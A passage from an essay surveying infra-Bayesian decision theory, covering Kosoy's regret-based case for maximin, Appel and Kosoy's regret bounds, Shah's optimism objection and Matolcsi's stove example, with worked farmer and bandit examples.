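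A Bayesian can also start from the idea that every even bit is 1, but he has to add probabilities for the odd bits, and a bad choice can make him lose bets. Suppose the odd entries are decimal digits instead, and he bets only on the even entries. His first hypothesis is that every even entry is 1 and the digits are uniformly random. His second is that every digit is 7 and each even entry is 1 with probability 0.4. The machine prints 7, 1, 7, 1 and so on. Each pair has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second, so his odds on the second quadruple with every pair. He soon bets on 0 in every even round and loses every time, although his first hypothesis predicted every even entry correctly.

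A large enough prior would prevent this. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction whose prior covers every computable sequence, learns to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence if they are always 1, even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. David Matolcsi describes the result in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* and adds that nobody knew whether it also holds when each even-numbered bit is 1 with a fixed probability below 1. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the result doesn't help an agent with limited computing power.

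### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

Some sets of hypotheses are impossible to learn. Suppose that under one hypothesis, pressing the left button first leads to permanent bliss and pressing the right button first leads to permanent misery, while under another the outcomes are swapped. No strategy has low regret under both. Learning theorists call such an irreversible choice a trap, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle traps. The theorems therefore cover cases where early mistakes don't do too much harm. One of Kosoy's theorems covers worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Nature does.

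The proof is easiest for bandit problems, named after slot machines, where the result of each round depends only on the machine the agent plays in that round. Matolcsi gives a strategy that learns any set of partial hypotheses of this kind. The agent usually plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.7 from one machine. By the law of large numbers, Nature can't hold that machine's average below 0.7 for long. Nature can make another machine look better for a while and then let it deteriorate, but the agent switches back once the other machine's average drops below 0.7. The agent's long-run average is therefore at least 0.7.

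Like the improved Bob, this agent keeps track of her results and never calculates a minimum. Maximin is only the standard for judging her. An agent whose actions have delayed effects needs hypotheses to plan, so the rule itself is more useful to her, but the bandit case shows that a guarantee of this kind doesn't always require an agent to follow maximin.

### The regret bounds of 2025

Appel and Kosoy ask how fast regret can fall for much broader sets of hypotheses. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent knows how they depend on her actions and observations, and that at least one of her hypotheses is true.

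Their agent forecasts with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far from every distribution it allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can keep winning forever. If there are n hypotheses, the forecasts' total error relative to a true one is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million hypotheses and δ = 1%, this is about 19, however many rounds there are. (The error on each round is a squared distance between distributions.)

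A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is only that a machine pays at least 0.7 on average, and the machine actually averages 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who makes money when the forecasts overestimate the agent's reward.

To choose an action, the agent weighs the reward she may lose against what she would learn about her hypotheses from the result. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard this trade-off is when her forecasts may be off by a given amount. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of that amount, and the forecasting errors accumulate slowly enough, her total regret over T rounds grows at a rate T^q with q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such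 power, no algorithm achieves such a rate.

One application is a decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which Nature may influence every transition. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), though one factor of H in the difference comes from a stricter assumption about the size of the rewards. The main improvement is from T^(2/3) to √T, which after a million episodes is the difference between 10,000 and 1,000. For a class of bandit problems from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the new bound is linear in the dimension of the hypothesis space, whereas the earlier one was quadratic.

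The upper and lower bounds don't match, and the algorithm for the decision process is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm with a feasible running time can achieve a regret of order √T in that setting. This is a serious gap in the defence of maximin, because Kosoy objects that Bayesians can't calculate with the hypotheses they would need.

The standard is also lower than the usual one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which a related branch of learning theory requires. Appel and Kosoy have reason to accept the lower standard, because in some of these decision processes regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

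Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They report that in an environment with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. One would expect this of an agent that maximises its worst-case value, so the experiment is better evidence that the rule can be programmed than that it is right.

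### Why not assume the best?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised infra-Bayesianism for a newsletter, saw nothing that forces an agent to consider the worst case. He thought best-case reasoning would give all the same results if one changed the rest of the theory to match. He didn't think an appeal to caution was enough, since human caution is quite different from assuming the worst.

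He was right about Newcomb's problem. An optimist can replace Kosoy's imaginary reward for a wrong prediction with an enormous penalty. Omega then predicts correctly in the best case, so the optimist also takes one box.

Kosoy replied that the symmetry fails for guarantees. If every even bit is 1, the agent can be sure of earning almost 500 in 1,000 rounds. In the best case she also guesses every odd bit correctly and earns 1,000, but no strategy gets her close to that if the odd bits are random. An agent can therefore learn to earn the payoff a hypothesis guarantees, but not the best payoff it allows. Shah accepted this part of the reply.

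He also worried that a set of distributions has to both describe the world and express caution. Suppose the odd bits come from someone who seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1, while an agent with no view about the odd bits never bets. She can avoid this problem by adding narrower hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis that each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.55 guarantees 0.1 per odd round, and she can test it against the sequence.

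Kosoy also claimed that one can write virtually any guarantee as a maximin problem. Suppose an agent sets a target for its expected utility in each environment, then a second list of higher targets, then a third, and so on. It wants a policy that meets the highest list possible. According to Kosoy's theorem, under mild assumptions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis has a maximin policy that does this. Kosoy had not published the theorem when she described it, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

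Minimax regret shows how such a translation can work. In a wet season the farmer's best crop is worth 10, and in a dry one it is worth 4. To minimise her largest regret, she sets targets of 10 − c and 4 − c and makes c as small as she can. Adding 6 to the value of every crop in a dry season makes the two targets equal:

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season, plus 6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 6 | 6 |
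| Sorghum | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Beans | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Maximin now selects beans, as minimax regret did for the original figures. Kosoy says that minimax regret reduces to maximin in general if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. But in the farmer's case the added amount also depends on which crops are for sale. The translation therefore keeps the main fault of minimax regret, which is that offering a crop nobody sows can reverse the choice between two others.

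The theorem, if correct, is useful to someone who already wants a guaranteed minimum in every environment. A Bayesian wants a high average and will accept bad results in some environments in exchange for better ones in others. He therefore has no list of minimum targets to translate, and the theorem gives him no reason to adopt one.

### Two notes on the decision rule

In a short note on the foundations of her theory, Kosoy calls maximin one of its postulates and doesn't derive it from more basic principles. She asks what would happen if Hurwicz's rule replaced it, and proves that in any single decision, an agent who follows Hurwicz's rule makes a choice that maximin would also permit for a smaller credal set.

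Here the rule weights an act's lowest and highest expected utilities over the set C by α and 1 − α. Take the act that it selects, and let p* be the distribution in C under which that act does best. Now replace each distribution p in C by αp + (1 − α)p*. The lowest expected utility of any act over the new set is

α × (its minimum over C) + (1 − α) × EU_p*.

This is never above the act's Hurwicz score, because EU_p* is never above the act's maximum over C. For the selected act, EU_p* equals that maximum, so any act that maximin selects from the new set also has the highest Hurwicz score.

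For the farmer whose probability of a wet season is between 0.4 and 0.7, α = 1/2 gives maize a score of 5.5, beans 5.3 and sorghum 4. Maize does best at 0.7, so her range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.7. The lowest expected utilities over that range are also 5.5, 5.3 and 4.

The smaller set depends on the menu, as the least favourable prior did. If the merchant sold only millet, worth (0, 9), and sorghum, the farmer would choose millet by 4.05 to 4. Millet does best at 0.4, so her range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.55, although she had learned nothing about the weather. At α = 0, the set shrinks to one distribution, and the same argument represents an extreme optimist as a Bayesian. The result is therefore better evidence of the flexibility of credal sets than of the merits of maximin. Wald's complete class theorem does something similar for expected utility, since it provides a prior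 for every admissible choice.

Kosoy hopes to extend the reduction to a wider class of rules, which take an act's minimum over each of several credal sets and value the act at the highest of these minima. Frick and colleagues derived the same formula by dropping the uncertainty aversion axiom. The argument extends easily to these rules because one can use the credal set that gives the chosen act its value, but that set also changes with the menu of available acts.

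A second note, by Kosoy, comes closer to a new foundation by asking which decision rules allow an agent to learn at all. She defines a rule as a continuous function D that assigns a number to every credal set over short stretches of the agent's history. A policy and a hypothesis together determine such a set, and the agent prefers the policy whose set has the highest number. The agent can learn a set of hypotheses under D if, as it becomes more patient, its policy's number approaches the highest possible number under each hypothesis.

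Maximin, like every rule in Hurwicz's family, allows an agent to learn some large natural classes of hypotheses. Rules under which enlarging the credal set never lowers its value also seem to allow this, though Kosoy finds them uninteresting because the agent can treat Nature as a helper. Learning fails in general under rules that add the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another, and under rules that add the worst case for a reward to the value given by one of these helper rules.

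A small example shows how the first kind fails. Each year a farmer can work her north field or her south field, and she values a policy at its guaranteed grain plus its guaranteed hay. One hypothesis is that the north field always yields a unit of grain, and another is that the south field always yields a unit of hay. Neither restricts anything else. Working the north field every year has a value of 1 under the first hypothesis, as does working the south field every year under the second. Suppose the north field in fact yields only grain and the south field only hay, and she works the north field in a fraction p of the years. Under the first hypothesis, her guaranteed grain is at most p, and her guaranteed hay is zero because the hypothesis allows a world without hay. She needs p close to 1 to learn the first hypothesis and close to 0 to learn the second, so no policy learns both. If she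 added grain and hay before taking the worst case, either field would give her the value of 1 that each hypothesis guarantees.

Kosoy leaves open whether any continuous rules pass the learnability test besides the Hurwicz family and those that favour larger sets. If none do, she thinks the result would be a novel justification of maximin, because as far as she knows nobody has used learnability as an axiom of choice. The question still seems to be open. Even if no other rules pass, that wouldn't refute Shah, because pure optimism passes. The test evaluates an optimist's policy by its best case, so the policy can pass without guaranteeing any reward.

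### Disasters the agent cannot affect

An agent who keeps an open mind about everything has to allow that a meteor may hit her house today. If her credal set includes that possibility, the meteor might decide all her choices. Infra-Bayesians avoid this by giving each partial hypothesis a prior probability and taking the minimum separately within each one:

V(f) = w_1 × (the minimum of EU_p(f) over C_1) + w_2 × (the minimum over C_2) + …

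Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to a hypothesis on which today is normal and 5% to one on which anything may happen, including the meteor. If she dies under the second hypothesis whatever she does, it adds the same amount to the value of every plan and doesn't affect her choice. A hypothesis on which a meteor makes everyone happy forever, whatever she does, wouldn't affect her choice either, for the same reason.

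One reader objected that some plans keep their value even if the meteor comes. An agent expecting the worst would spend her time on pleasure and tearful goodbyes. The utilities in this table show when that happens:

| Plan | Normal day | Worst case if anything may happen | Value with weights 95% and 5% | Value under maximin without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Work after a quick call to her parents | 9.99 | 0.5 | 9.52 | 0.5 |
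| A day of goodbyes | 6 | 1 | 5.75 | 1 |

The reader is right if there are no weights, and she spends the day on goodbyes. Once weights are added, the possibility of a meteor leads her only to make a phone call that takes almost no effort.

But the weights are probabilities, and an agent under radical uncertainty is supposed to have none that she trusts. Kosoy has several answers. An agent might begin with a prior over complete hypotheses that is too complex to calculate with, and replace each one with a simpler partial hypothesis that it satisfies. She can also treat the weights as priorities that determine how much regret she tolerates against each hypothesis. If her average regret over the prior is 0.001, her regret against a hypothesis with a weight of 1% is at most 0.1. Appel and Kosoy's bounds apply to every hypothesis in the set and need no prior. These answers make the weights easier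 to interpret, but in a single choice the agent's decision can still depend on whether she gives the meteor a weight of 5% or 50%.

A critic of imprecise probabilities objects more generally that if an agent's set of probabilities is wide enough to reflect real ignorance, every option might end in catastrophe, and maximin can only compare disasters. Kosoy would answer that the agent isn't restricted to one wide set. The agent may also have a hypothesis that puts a low limit on her chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. If so, she will learn it and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what she can't learn. This answer depends on the agent having such a hypothesis and on its being true. A stroke is also an awkward example, because the learning theorems don't cover accidents from which the agent can't recover.

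### How detailed the hypotheses must be

Matolcsi doubts that hypotheses simple enough to use would suffice. He describes an agent who has learned that a hot stove always burns her hand but has no view about anything else. Suppose she loses 3 on each rainy day, nothing on a fine day, and 1 when she touches the stove. Her hypothesis allows rain every day, so the best she can guarantee is an average loss of 3.

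Now suppose she touches the stove as long as rain and sunshine have strictly alternated, and never touches it once the pattern has broken. If the pattern lasts, she loses an average of 1.5 to the weather and 1 to the stove each day, for a total of 2.5, which is still better than 3. This policy can't push her below the guarantee, so she has essentially no regret, even if she burns her hand every day. Low infra-regret therefore does not ensure that an agent acts on what she has learned. It only stops her from doing worse than the guarantee, and good luck elsewhere can offset losses she could easily have avoided.

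A more detailed hypothesis closes the gap, even if it is incomplete. In a harder case from Matolcsi, it rains exactly on those days whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, which is about 60.8% of days. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is only that every day divisible by 4 or 9 is dry. She loses 2 a day on average if it rains on all the other days, so the hypothesis guarantees an average loss of at most 2. If she would touch the stove whenever she saw the true pattern, Nature could produce that pattern and cost her about 1.82 + 1 = 2.82 a day. This is well above 2, so her regret would be high. An agent with low regret therefore can't have this habit.

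Infra-Bayesians hope that a manageable set of rough hypotheses covers most situations in this way. Matolcsi is sceptical, because the agent seems to need a hypothesis for nearly every kind of good luck she might have. She could try a general hypothesis that everything apart from the stove does her at most some average amount of harm, but the average has to be taken over some period. If the period is a fixed number of days, longer and longer runs of good and bad weather will eventually refute every version of the hypothesis. If it is her whole lifetime, she may be unable to learn the hypothesis, because she would have to spend half her life touching stoves to test the claim that a stove burns people for half a lifetime and then turns things to gold.

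Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm has no reason to touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis makes it worthwhile, and that people discovered chemistry through such exploration. Matolcsi answered that the agent has already explored, and that a change in the weather shouldn't make it forget what it learned. Kosoy then proposed a stricter standard than low regret, under which the agent's policy must converge to one that stays optimal when a little random noise disturbs the world. She withdrew it soon afterwards because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. She concluded tentatively that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, since there might always be some way it helps.

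She considers it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and practical to compute with. Her evidence is that deep learning, a fairly simple method, does well in many different fields. This is encouraging, but a Bayesian could cite the same success, so it doesn't favour partial hypotheses in particular. Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees anyone can currently prove are fairly weak, though better than the classical ones.

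### Results instead of coherence

In Kosoy's argument, the test of an agent is what she earns, whereas in Milnor's theorem and Gilboa and Schmeidler's it is whether her preferences fit together. An agent who violates independence can say that her long-run average payoff never falls below what a true hypothesis guarantees, and a sceptic who dislikes the axiom of uncertainty aversion can still value that guarantee. The argument also avoids the question of whether the credal sets are really beliefs, since they serve as conditions that the world may or may not meet.

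As a justification of maximin, though, the argument fails the first test of a representation theorem, because agents who don't follow the rule can satisfy the standard. The bandit player meets it without taking a minimum, and so does the agent who burns her hand whenever the weather alternates. The argument also doesn't derive a credal set from the agent's choices. It takes the hypotheses as given, and an agent with poor hypotheses gets a poor guarantee. Since regret disappears only over many rounds, the argument has little bearing on a choice made once, such as Rawls's choice of principles for a society.

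A Bayesian can offer a guarantee of the same form. If the true environment is one of his hypotheses and the hypotheses are learnable, his average regret also goes to zero, and it is measured against a higher standard, the best policy for that environment. Kosoy's case therefore depends on how often each condition holds. A partial hypothesis is true in more environments than any complete hypothesis that satisfies it, but the fewer environments it rules out, the less it guarantees. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, and in the game with the printed bits it guarantees zero.
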